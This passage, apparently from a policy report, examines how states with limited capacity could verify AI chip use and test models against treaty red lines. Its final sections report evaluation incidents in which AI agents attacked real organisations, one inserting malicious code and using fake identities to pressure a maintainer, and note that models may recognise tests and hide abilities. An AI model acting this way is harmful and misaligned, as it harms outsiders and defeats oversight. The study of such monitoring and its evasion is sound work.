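At the useful speed assumed above, 760 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in 38 days. The American rule would therefore miss some training runs that the MIRI draft prohibits, and it does not apply to customers from most countries. It was not meant to enforce a global red line. A treaty that relied on it would have to set a much lower limit and cover every customer.

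### The case that a few powers are enough

The ability of most states to inspect data centres matters less if a few governments can deny a project its chips. After the new American rule, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause shipments of AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. One company and one government could thus interrupt the legal supply to four countries without their consent. A coalition of the United States and China would have still more leverage. Scher and colleagues expect that it could bring nearly all other states into an agreement and suppress AI development in the rest by withholding chips and the equipment to make them.

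Large projects are also hard to hide in small markets. In the Super Micro case, the Bangkok company that bought the servers would have needed about 100 megawatts of data-centre space to run them, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres. The poorest countries have even less, so a cluster on the scale of Colossus would stand out immediately.

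Powerful states can also put pressure on host countries. Under the American rule, countries that "tolerate evasion" may face import restrictions and tighter chip controls. Within two weeks of the rule taking effect, a Malaysian deputy minister had told parliament that the country would comply, and the government had directed data-centre operators to follow it. On this view, the money for training inspectors around the world would be better spent at the chip factories.

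This case is convincing for very large projects and for chips that no one has sold yet, but less so for the existing stock. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not from their share of the total. A highly concentrated supply chain can still leak 3% of its output, which is enough for many thousand-chip clusters. The Bangkok example also gives the case only partial support, because anyone who compared the order with the available space could see the mismatch, yet the sales reached $2.5 billion. Nvidia disputes that the mismatch was a warning sign and says that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country is an opportunity.

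A government under outside pressure may be willing to help but still not know who is using its data centres. When the American rule took effect, Malaysia's trade ministry had no details from operators about their customers in China, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*. Operators had never had to disclose this information, and many had signed confidentiality agreements. Some rent out only the building and its power supply, so they may not know who ultimately uses the chips.

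### Are data-centre hubs the weak point?

The new licence requirement covers Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia, Brazil and, on separate terms, the United Arab Emirates, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). These countries have, or expect to have, large data centres and foreign customers, and they worry American officials more than the poorest states do.

Malaysia fits the description of a hub with thin oversight. It has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021 (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026) and has approved 117 projects (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips and then re-exported them unused (*Malaysia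 To Review Alleged NVIDIA Chip Re-Exports, Draft Data Centre Law*). Asked about Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, he said he could not see what law would let the government investigate a company that bought chips for its own data centres (*Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). The government is drafting a law that would make operators disclose their sites' locations, their electricity use and the number of chips they import.

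Malaysia has done better at the border. In October 2026 its customs officers seized 30 servers worth about $12 million at Kuala Lumpur airport, after a seizure of 72 servers in June. The paperwork for the October shipment allegedly listed the servers as electronic components. Malaysia can evidently catch false paperwork, but enforcing a ban on training depends more on seeing what happens to the chips that stay in the country, which it cannot yet do.

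Singapore is a poor example of a lower-capacity state. Its police and courts are capable, and it has charged four people and four companies with fraud involving servers. But the government says it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Training and equipment would not change that position, but a treaty Singapore had signed might.

The list of suspect countries also reflects where people looked. American investigators and journalists were searching for chips bound for China, so they concentrated on China's neighbours and places with usable trade records. A country with few journalists and poor customs data could host a 1,000-chip cluster without appearing in any of these studies. Official records can also be incomplete. The government has confirmed no comparable smuggling case in India, yet C4ADS lists the country among its diversion routes. Capable states have gaps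 too, since two of the four main cases began with suppliers in the United States.

Even so, data-centre hubs are probably the most serious weak point for now. A project that rents 1,000 chips in an existing hub avoids the smuggling, construction and new power line it would need in a country without data centres, each of which creates another chance of detection. Help with monitoring would therefore do the most good in the few countries that host thousands of chips for foreign customers and don't know who those customers are.

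This ranking would change if much smaller clusters became dangerous. Countries with hardly any data centres would then need regular searches too, and supply records would be less useful because they would include so many small buyers. This kind of assistance might also work only for a limited time. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that if a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, control through compute would probably become infeasible. It would then fail in rich and poor states alike, and assistance to poorer states would not fix it.

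### Models that anyone can download

A ban on use is harder to enforce through chips, because running a finished model takes far less hardware than training one. As a rule of thumb, a language model needs about two operations per parameter to produce each token (a word or part of a word). A model with 100 billion parameters would therefore need 2 × 10^14 operations to write a thousand tokens, or half a second of useful work on one H100 chip. Real systems are slower, but a register of large clusters would still miss most forbidden uses.

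Anyone can already download capable models such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, and no treaty could recall the copies. Scher and colleagues estimate that training these two models took about four and five times the draft's limit, respectively. If merely running such a model could cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control the use of chips as well as training, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge would require more invasive measures. The amount of hardware such models need may also keep falling. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* concludes that developers' own techniques matter more for fitting capabilities into smaller, cheaper models than for gaining a large lead at the frontier.

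The best time to prevent the spread of a dangerous model is before its developer publishes it, and most leading developers are in the United States and China. Stronger regulators in Tanzania could not make up for a failure in either country. In the United States, the November rule removed one relevant power, an export-control category for model weights (the internal numbers that make up a trained model). The previous administration had created the category in January 2025, but no one had ever enforced it.

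Once a model is public, the effect of weak enforcement depends on who is harmed. A government that breaks the ban by using a downloaded model to monitor its own population harms its own citizens, but the ban can still protect people elsewhere. Such a government also needs cameras, databases and contractors, which local courts and auditors could examine if they were independent enough. A criminal group that uses the same model for cyberattacks can harm people in any country. The victims' governments would then need the state where the group operates to preserve computer records, identify the attackers and arrest them, and that state may have no AI data centres.

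## What would a state need to know which AI chips it hosts and what they are used for?

A host government can demand import declarations, electricity bills and leases that outsiders rarely see, but it still has to use them to establish reliably which chips are on its territory. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives two reasons to start with hardware: frontier AI requires large amounts of it, and big clusters are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) breaks the task into four questions.

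1. Does the country contain large clusters that nobody has declared?
2. Do the declared clusters do any work that nobody has declared?
3. Did the declared work happen as described?
4. Does that work comply with the rules?

A violator will exploit the weakest part of a system of checks. In 2026 a government could use existing tools to go a long way towards finding out which AI chips it hosts. To find out what they are used for, it would have to rely mainly on business records, because direct checks of what chips compute are still prototypes.

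### Two surveys written for rival powers

The two main technical surveys of the subject are the paper by Baker and colleagues and Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). Scher and Thiergart in effect ask how the United States and China could check each other. They assume that a cheating state would be willing to spend billions, and they find that most of the technical tools need years of research. They also argue that physical access can often replace technology, since inspectors who can enter a data centre and count chips have less need for reporting mechanisms built into the chips.

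Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and propose six layers of checks:

- security features inside the chips, which could sign a record of what each chip computed;
- network taps, devices that copy a sample of the data passing between chips;
- sensors such as power meters, combined with trusted computers that repeat part of the declared work;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
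- national intelligence.

Any one layer, if fully built, could be enough to answer all four questions. Combining them helps because they would fail for different reasons. If a flaw in a chip's design defeated the first layer, for example, an engineer could still report a violation. If three layers each had an independent 50% chance of catching a violation, it would escape all three one time in eight. The layers that rely on people also protect the technical ones, because tampering with chips or sensors takes accomplices who might report it.

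That calculation holds only if the layers are independent, which is harder to arrange in a small state. If the same three officials install the sensors, interview the staff and answer the hotline, one bribe could defeat several layers.

The surveys also assume that one state is proving its compliance to another, but a government with one data centre and no specialists has to check a private operator first and then convince other states that it checked properly. The cheater is likely to be a company or its customer, so a tool that a great power's intelligence service could break may still be good enough. If the government is involved in the cheating, other states will need evidence that does not come through that government.

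The government also has a strong reason to document its search. Baker and colleagues suggest that an international body could expect the host to notice violations first and treat a failure to report one as a sign of complicity, which would make a state that simply did not know what its tenants were doing look guilty.

In 2026, a lower-capacity state could run only the interviews and the whistleblower programme, two of the six verification layers, with its own staff. Baker and colleagues suggest that states with weak intelligence services could rely on states with stronger ones, which would decide what to share. For the rest, the state would depend on methods such as site inspections, cameras, financial audits and satellite images. Baker and colleagues class these methods as supplements because a determined state could get around them, but they would make cheating considerably harder for an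 ordinary company.

### Import records and a chip register

A state can track its AI chips with a register of each chip's serial number, owner and location, which owners update whenever a chip moves. Customs is the natural place to start the register. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how an official can trace a random sample of chips by comparing the invoice, the air waybill or bill of lading, the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's receiving log. The paper is about American export controls, but a customs office could make the same comparison for imports. Chips may change hands several times, passing from Nvidia to a server builder, then to one of a few large distributors, and then to one of many small resellers.

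These records can show that a shipment arrived and who took delivery, but not that the chips stayed. Smugglers can also forge the records. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as low and expect it to work mainly against less sophisticated offenders.

Chips that arrived before the register existed are another problem. Scher and Thiergart think a register could be running within a year but warn that nobody had centrally tracked the millions of chips already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, but the sites Epoch has identified hold only 15% of the total.

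The host state needs a law that makes importers declare serial numbers, officers who can recognise an AI server, and a simple database. It also needs an independent record to check against the importer's paperwork, which is harder to get. American exporters file the details of each shipment electronically, but only US agencies can see the filings. Without them, a customs officer can do little more than compare an importer's invoice with the same importer's packing list. Access to exporters' records would probably be worth more than new equipment, and it would cost little.

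### Declarations by owners and customers

In Baker and colleagues' framework, owners declare their clusters and users declare what they run on them. Ownership is less sensitive to declare. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, so states can probably disclose where their data centres are. A full declaration of use would include a model's weights, training data and code. These are among a developer's most valuable property, so a ministry with poor cybersecurity should avoid holding them.

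A narrower declaration, which could give the customer's name, the number of chips, the hours of use and the purpose, would be enough for a first check. Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing how much capacity cloud providers sell to each customer, and rate this method as new but moderately effective. They have less confidence in comparing the declared purpose with the customer's line of business, because customers can easily invent a plausible story.

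Such audits could measure use in chip-hours, which already appear on cloud bills. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour. Under the MIRI draft, a training run would need approval starting at about 7,000 chip-hours (ten chips for a month) and would be illegal above about 694,000 chip-hours (950 chips for a month). An auditor can find customers of that size without expertise in machine learning.

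Customers could divide a large run among several accounts, so the provider has to find out who owns each one. Commercial software can search company filings for ownership links, but it works best before the sale and does not monitor customers afterwards. The law also has to bind tenants and cloud providers, not just the owner of the building. A government could do all this in 2026 if it had the legal power and an analyst to read the returns. Visiting auditors could help at first, although there is no official accreditation for them yet, even in the United States.

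### Electricity records and satellite images

An AI data centre draws a large amount of power that hardly changes between day and night. Cryptocurrency mines, refrigerated warehouses and some factories use power in a similar way, so this pattern is a reason to investigate a site but does not prove that it hosts AI chips.

Satellites can identify AI sites without the host's cooperation, but only large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts and need cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive outside. In one test, image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. This is a single study with few small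 sites, so satellites may be able to detect smaller sites than it suggests, especially when intelligence agencies use them.

Large electricity users are easier to find in a small country. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a load of 100 kilowatts is hard to pick out among millions of similar commercial customers in the United States. A small national utility may have few enough customers above 1 megawatt for an official to telephone each one. This method would miss sites that generate their own power, for which fuel deliveries might be a better clue.

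The authority can also check a declaration against electricity records. If an owner registers 5,000 H100s but the building draws 20 megawatts all year, the authority should ask what else is inside. For this, the state needs hourly data from its utilities and a few weeks of an engineer's time each year. Other governments or companies could supply the satellite images and someone to interpret them.

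### Checking where a chip is

Some chips can help prove their own location. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key built into the hardware. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply returns within two milliseconds, the chip is at most about 200 kilometres away. A slow reply proves little, because network delays could cause it. Replies to several landmarks narrow the area where the chip could be.

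Avellar and Grunewald describe several ways to cheat. An owner can add delay to hide a chip's position, or use fast private fibre to make a distant chip seem closer. An attacker could also take over a landmark server. Scher and Thiergart worry most about theft of the secret key, which would let another device impersonate the chip. The method also cannot find chips stored in a crate or warehouse, because it only works on chips that are switched on and connected.

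In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected this tool to take two to four years, and it has arrived near the early end of that range. Researchers have built a rough version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. Around the start of December 2026, The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reported that Nvidia would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its tracking technology. Avellar and Grunewald cite costs of under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of landmarks.

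American law may add to the pressure. Congressional leaders have agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed in early December, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Avellar and Grunewald quote a requirement in the act for location verification in exported chips, but ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과* (2026) reported that the version a House committee approved in March does not require companies to install tracking technology.

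This tool suits a lower-capacity state because it needs hardly any local staff. But Nvidia runs the servers, so the state would need an agreement to receive the results. It might also need a landmark server on its own territory, because a server in a neighbouring country could show that a chip is within 200 kilometres without showing which side of the border it is on.

Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby American embassy within 24 to 48 hours, which is meant to leave too little time to fetch a chip from abroad. Nobody appears to have tried this. A red-lines treaty would probably need a more neutral place to receive the chips, with secure storage and staff who can spot fakes.

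### Inspection, in person and by video

Physical inspection is the most mature way to confirm that registered chips are where they should be. Before a visit, the operator sends the inspectors an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks and the names of the people who will host the visit. The inspectors then compare a random sample of chips with the inventory, photograph what they find and report discrepancies. Without a register, they can still notice that a building is far too small for the chips delivered to it, but they can't tell whether the right chips are there.

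Inspectors also have to expect deception. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the smugglers filled a site with dummy servers carrying copied labels and serial numbers, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald therefore advise inspectors to check identities, look for tampered labels and make sure the equipment works. A stronger test is to have a running chip sign a message with its secret key.

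*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspection as deployable now and names labour as its main limitation. That limitation matters less to a country with one site than to the United States. The host has to give inspectors the right to enter without notice and supply two or three trained people. It could borrow more experienced inspectors for the first visits.

Video can reduce the number of trips. An auditor abroad tells someone on site where to point the camera and sets unexpected tasks, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. These tasks make it harder to substitute a recording or an AI-generated feed. In Avellar and Grunewald's design, a company employee holds the camera. A local official could hold it instead, which would require little knowledge of chips and remove one opportunity for the company to cheat.

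Inspecting declared sites reveals little about undeclared ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency learned this in Iraq, where it failed to detect a secret weapons programme partly because it focused at first on declared facilities. AMC Insights (2026) proposes that anomalies in power or chip-export data should trigger AI inspections automatically, because governments hesitate to accuse a violator with a powerful ally. An automatic rule would also help officials in a small state who are reluctant to accuse their largest foreign investor.

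### Checking what the chips compute

The basic idea is compute accounting, in which the operator reports what its chips were used for during all the hours they worked, and inspectors test whether the report is true. If inspectors can confirm the use of nearly all the chip-hours, too few are left unexplained for a forbidden run.

How accurately a state must account for chip use depends on the red line. A site with 15,000 H100s has about 131 million chip-hours a year, and a run of 10^24 FLOP takes 694,000 of them, or about 0.5%. An operator could spread the run across the year, so the account would have to be accurate to within half a percent. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for activities that occupy thousands of chips for months, such as 5,000 chips working for three months, which would use about 8% of the same site's yearly capacity. They warn that sensors outside the chips leave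 considerable margins of error, so these methods may not be precise enough for a limit as low as the MIRI draft's.

One way to test the account is to rerun random parts of the declared work on trusted computers and check whether the results match. The operator has to hand over code and data, so both sides must trust the computers to reveal only the result of the check. Software may be easier to trust with this than human inspectors, who can't be made to forget what they have seen. Lawfare makes this point in describing a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the developer Anthropic, and adds that all parties can inspect a program in advance. A state with one data centre could hardly justify building its own trusted cluster and would have to share one.

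Another approach is to physically prevent large training runs. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The groups could still answer users' text questions but could not efficiently train one large model together. Inspectors would check the cables and network equipment. This requires no access to code and might suit a state without AI specialists. But a single group of 128 H100s could still reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven and a half months. Under the MIRI draft, the groups would have to be much smaller, or someone would have to check what each group was computing.

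Security features in the chips would give the clearest view of what the chips are used for, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current features can resist a skilled attacker, and fixing some flaws would require replacing the chips. Network taps and sensors can be added to existing data centres, though precise results might require one device per chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead focuses on the link between the data centre and the outside world. Monitoring that link might be more manageable at a small site, but inspectors would still have to work out what happened inside.

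Several groups began building such systems in 2026. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo says it is developing a pilot that recomputes work on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips with network taps. According to the same post, the start-up Lucid Computing is running a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes both its failures and its successes. These are the builders' own descriptions, and neither project seems to have run in a lower-capacity state. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a workshop report, says it is feasible with current methods to prove which version of a model is running. A national authority could then check whether a company is using the same model that another body tested.

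*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a system that engineers could quickly add to existing data centres. The operator first commits to its records, for example by handing over a short digital fingerprint of each one, which reveals nothing about the contents but exposes any later change. The system then samples the records at random. A small state could store the fingerprints cheaply and leave the analysis to visiting specialists.

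Estimates of when all this will be ready are uncertain. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report, estimated that states could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Until then, the host state can require operators to keep detailed logs and can audit the operators' customers. This would catch careless violators and leave evidence to examine later with better tools.

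### Interviews and whistleblowers

Employees may know about a violation that no instrument detects. Baker and colleagues recommend regular private meetings between staff and inspectors, anonymous reporting and financial rewards. Routine interviews can also expose inconsistencies in the stories of people who did not intend to reveal anything. These methods need no new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

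Whistleblowing is likely to work better where developers are based than where the chips are. OpenAI's technical report on its GPT-4 model lists 287 contributors, any of whom could have raised an alarm if the project had been forbidden. A data centre may have only a few dozen local employees, who see racks and cables but not the code that customers run from abroad. They could report unregistered servers but might not know about an illegal training run. Anonymity is also hard to protect in such a small group.

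An American bill offers a model for the legal protections. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, it would give people who report smuggling 10% to 30% of the resulting fines, forbid employers to retaliate and require an investigation of credible reports within 60 days. In a country where fines are small, a share of them might be too little for anyone to risk a job. Foreign donors could pay for the rewards and run a hotline. Basing the hotline outside the country would protect callers from officials with ties to the operator.

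### A country with one 20-megawatt site

If a state's only large data centre draws 20 megawatts, it could hold 20,000 H100 chips at the 1 kilowatt per chip that Koopmanschap and Barten use, or about 13,000 at the 1.5 kilowatts per chip of xAI's Colossus. A reasonable working figure is 15,000 chips, in about 1,900 servers of eight chips each, worth roughly $450 million at 2025 prices. Newer chips draw more power and perform more computation, so there would be fewer of them, and an ordinary web-hosting site might contain hardly any AI chips.

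The whole site could perform 10^24 FLOP in under two days, and 1,000 of its chips could do so in a month. Quarterly visits would therefore probably miss a violation in progress, but they would serve to confirm the inventory and secure the records.

The number of chips inspectors need to check depends on the smallest loss the authority wants to detect. If 1,000 of the 15,000 chips were missing, a random sample of 44 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. For the same chance, the sample would have to be about 300 if 150 chips were missing, and about 2,600 if 16 were missing. A routine visit can easily detect a large diversion, but inspectors would need to check about one chip in six to be equally sure of detecting the theft of two servers, which hold 16 chips.

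Random return requests would add more work here than Avellar and Grunewald expect. They cite a study in which data-centre staff replaced 0.45% of Nvidia chips a year because of faults, and conclude that returns would add only a small fraction to this work. At this site 0.45% is about 68 chips, so 44 returns would increase the work by almost two-thirds, though an operator of this size could probably still manage that.

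A year's records would include the initial register, four quarterly updates, import papers for every new server, and monthly reports on electricity use and on customers above 7,000 chip-hours. The table gives a rough estimate of the work, based on assumed durations that could easily be wrong by half.

| Work in the first year | Amount | Person-days |
|---|---|---|
| Full count of the site | 4 people for 5 days | 20 |
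| Routine inspections, with preparation | 4 visits by 3 people for 3 days | 36 |
| Surprise inspections | 2 visits by 3 people for 3 days | 18 |
| Video checks | 6 days for 2 people | 12 |
| Visits to other suspicious sites | 5 visits by 2 people for 2 days | 20 |
| Register and import records | 2 days a week | 100 |
| Electricity and customer records | 5 days a month | 60 |
| Interviews, follow-up and reports | 2 days a week | 100 |
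| Total | | 366 |

At 220 working days a year, this is less than two full-time jobs. The range of skills is the bigger problem, because the work needs a lawyer, a customs specialist, an electrical engineer and someone who knows servers. A team of four or five people with other duties would be more practical than two full-time inspectors and would make collusion harder.

Outside help would be most useful in three ways. Foreign exporters could provide their sales records before the first chip count, and experienced inspectors could carry out the count with the local team. Two specialists could then visit twice a year, for two weeks each time, to examine logs and network equipment. This would provide 40 person-days a year of work by specialists the country has little reason to employ permanently. Whether outsiders should take over more of the work depends partly on sovereignty and cost.

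With this programme, the state could be fairly sure where its registered chips are and who rents them. It would know much less about what those customers compute, and it could still miss clusters of a few dozen chips elsewhere in the country.

| Tool | Readiness in 2026 | Host state's task | Useful assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import records and chip register | Usable | Require serial numbers and maintain the register | Exporters' records, database, customs training |
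| Declarations and customer audits | Usable, but with little experience | Bind owners, cloud providers and tenants by law | Model law, visiting auditors |
| Electricity records | Usable for large sites | Obtain hourly data from utilities | Training for an engineer |
| Satellite images | Usable above about 10 megawatts | Visit suspicious sites | Images and analysis |
| Location checks | Early commercial use | Negotiate access to results, host a landmark server | Server, agreement with the manufacturer |
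| Random chip returns | Untested | Allow a secure reception point | Spare chips, trained staff |
| On-site inspection | Usable | Grant entry without notice, employ inspectors | Joint visits, training |
| Video inspection | Usable, but open to fakery | Send an official to hold the camera | Remote auditors, secure cameras |
| Limits on connections between chips | Possible with existing equipment, but untested | Inspect cables and network equipment | Specialists to design the limits |
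| Repeating work, network taps and sensors | Prototypes | Make operators keep logs, store fingerprints | Shared trusted cluster, visiting specialists |
| Interviews and whistleblowing | Usable | Protect staff and meet them regularly | Foreign hotline, money for rewards |

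## What would a state need to judge whether an AI system crosses a red line?

Chip records can show that a company had enough computing power to build a forbidden system, but not what the system can do. Finding that out requires a capability evaluation, in which testers give the system questions or tasks and analyse its responses. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes related tests that check for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody assigned, or that examine a company's safety procedures.

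Autonomous cyberattack is a useful red line to follow through the whole process because government institutes already test for it and some of those tests went badly wrong in July 2026. No treaty bans autonomous cyberattack yet, so the threshold in this example is invented.

### From a ban to a threshold

Suppose a treaty forbids AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks on their own. That wording gives a tester nothing to measure. Before any testing starts, the treaty's technical body has to decide:

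- how much human help a system may receive and still count as autonomous, for example none after the first instruction;
- what counts as an attack, for example taking over a simulated company network of 20 computers;
- how often the system has to succeed, for example in one attempt out of ten;
- which version matters: the one the public can use, or the same model with its safeguards switched off.

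Each decision changes which systems are illegal. If only a successful attack counts, a system that attacks real targets and fails would be legal. If the threshold is very low, the ban would cover tools that security firms use to find weaknesses in their clients' networks. If only the public version counts, a developer could comply by adding filters, which anyone who stole the model could remove.

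The required success rate also determines how many attempts testers need. A system that succeeds one time in ten will fail ten attempts in a row about 35% of the time. Testers need 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, and about 300 if the treaty sets the line at one in a hundred.

### Access to the model

Testers can examine an open-weight model without asking the developer. In *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a 2026 brief for the non-profit Partnership on AI, Dias estimates that the work takes at least four to eight high-end chips for a medium or large model and possibly dozens for a very large one. Google's cloud prices range from about $500 a month for its weakest AI chips to $64,000 for its strongest.

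Most leading models are closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights and customers send requests over the internet. A regulator with an ordinary account would mainly be testing the developer's classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) can switch these filters off because it is a trusted testing partner, according to its *Incident Report*. A low score obtained without that access doesn't show that the model lacks the ability being tested.

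Testers also need to see every step the system takes. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, recommend recording an AI agent's reasoning as well as its final result, because the reasoning can reveal unsafe behaviour even when the outcome is harmless. (An agent is an AI system that works through a task over many steps, using software tools.)

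A lower-capacity state has little power to demand any of this. In September 2026 six American companies pledged to work with an independent evaluator, but a voluntary pledge gives a foreign regulator no right of access. Dias points out that an American privacy law also stops companies from giving users' messages to foreign authorities, even in anonymised form, unless the foreign country has a suitable agreement with the United States. A state investigating whether someone had used a chatbot for an attack would need those messages. Some governments may hesitate to ask, since the EU's AI rules drew threats of American tariffs and most developing countries are less able to withstand such pressure.

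### Choosing tests and drawing out full ability

Testers can use existing tests. Cybench contains 40 professional-level hacking puzzles and Intercode contains 79 easier ones. In both, the system has to find a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is more realistic because the system has to work its way through a simulated network.

The choice of test can affect the result more than anything else. Seah and colleagues describe a joint exercise in which British, EU and Australian testers ran two open models on both sets of puzzles, Intercode and Cybench. One model solved more than half of Intercode with a budget of 125,000 tokens, while both models barely reached 5% on Cybench with 150,000. The testers also varied the instructions, the tools and the randomness of the models' output, and most of these changes made little difference. A government that lets a developer choose the test therefore gives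 it a lot of influence over the result.

Testers then have to draw out the system's full ability, because a determined attacker would do the same. This means giving it suitable tools, enough working time and several attempts. Of two models tested, one solved 57% of the Intercode puzzles in some of its ten attempts but not in others, and the figure for the other was 49%. An attacker may need to succeed only once, so an average over all attempts would understate the danger. Doubling the token budget from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes for these two models, but Seah and colleagues warn that more capable models might use the extra budget better.

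Faulty tests can also hide a model's ability. The instructions for one puzzle gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another required a download that the test computer could not make. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. Somebody has to read the transcripts to notice these problems. An institute that collected only the scores could report a model as safer than it is.

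### Interpreting the result and deciding

Suppose the testers run the invented test 30 times. If the system never succeeds, they can be 95% confident that its true success rate is below about 10%, which just satisfies the threshold. If it succeeds twice, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 22%, so the testers still don't know whether the system satisfies the threshold.

The decision would then depend on who has the burden of proof. If the law makes the developer prove safety, the authority can block the release and ask for more tests. If the state has to prove a violation, as in a criminal case, it would probably have to allow the release. The authority could also take a middle course, such as restricting who may use the system until another institute has repeated the test.

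Even a clear result applies only to the conditions of the test. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative about other settings. According to Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, the problem is worse for groups of agents than for single models, because more things can affect the outcome. It would therefore be prudent to set a warning level, well below the red line, at which the developer has to add safeguards.

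### Leaked answers and models that notice the test

Keeping a test secret is one way to stop models from memorising the answers. Scale AI, which produces AI tests, keeps secret the 600 questions of DualChem, a chemistry test it developed with the US government's AI testing centre. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, a Scale executive argues that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones. The company has an interest in selling such tests, but the argument is sound.

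Test questions that leak into training data can distort a result in either direction. A model that has memorised hacking puzzles will seem more dangerous than it is, which could lead a state to ban a harmless system. A model will also seem safer than it is if it has memorised how to refuse the harmful requests in a published safety test.

Models that recognise a test can also distort the result, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that leading systems are getting better at recognising tests. Models might hide their abilities, but in the joint exercise, recognition sometimes made agents look less safe. One agent complied with a request to create a fake identity, but described the task as a simulation and warned that such simulations should be used responsibly. The testers counted at least seven cases in English in which an agent seemed aware that the situation was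 artificial. They recommend more realistic tools, which would help but could also make cyber tests more dangerous.

### When a test attacks real targets

In July 2026 agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Nearly 700 agents coordinated the attack, according to AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026). On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Out-Law, a legal news service, reported that some commentators wondered whether the developers were advertising how powerful their products were.

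That suspicion is harder to hold about AISI, a government body that reported a similar failure of its own in August. It had run a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

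AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters to test the models' full capabilities. Nobody had told the agents to attack outsiders. Some of the instructions contained mistakes that made the challenge look impossible within its rules, although agents also misbehaved in runs without those mistakes.

Nine of the ten runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which AISI had run 43 times, and one involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had run 35 times. The runs were not fully independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. If they had been independent, a laboratory that tested GPT-5.6 Sol only ten times would have had about a three-in-four chance of seeing no such run.

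Whether these systems crossed a red line would depend on the treaty's definition. The most serious attacks failed, and the public cannot use the models in the configuration that AISI tested. A ban on successful attacks by publicly available systems would therefore not apply, but a ban on attempted attacks by any system probably would.

The incident is a strong reason for a lower-capacity state not to run this kind of test at home. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI's security staff noticed it on 28 July through general monitoring that was not designed for the test. They contained it within about an hour. An institute without such staff might learn of an attack from its victims, who could be in another country and might take it for an attack by the state itself. AISI is now tightening its controls on internet access and adding monitoring that can block an agent during a test. A state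 running these tests would need both from the start.

### Testing together across languages

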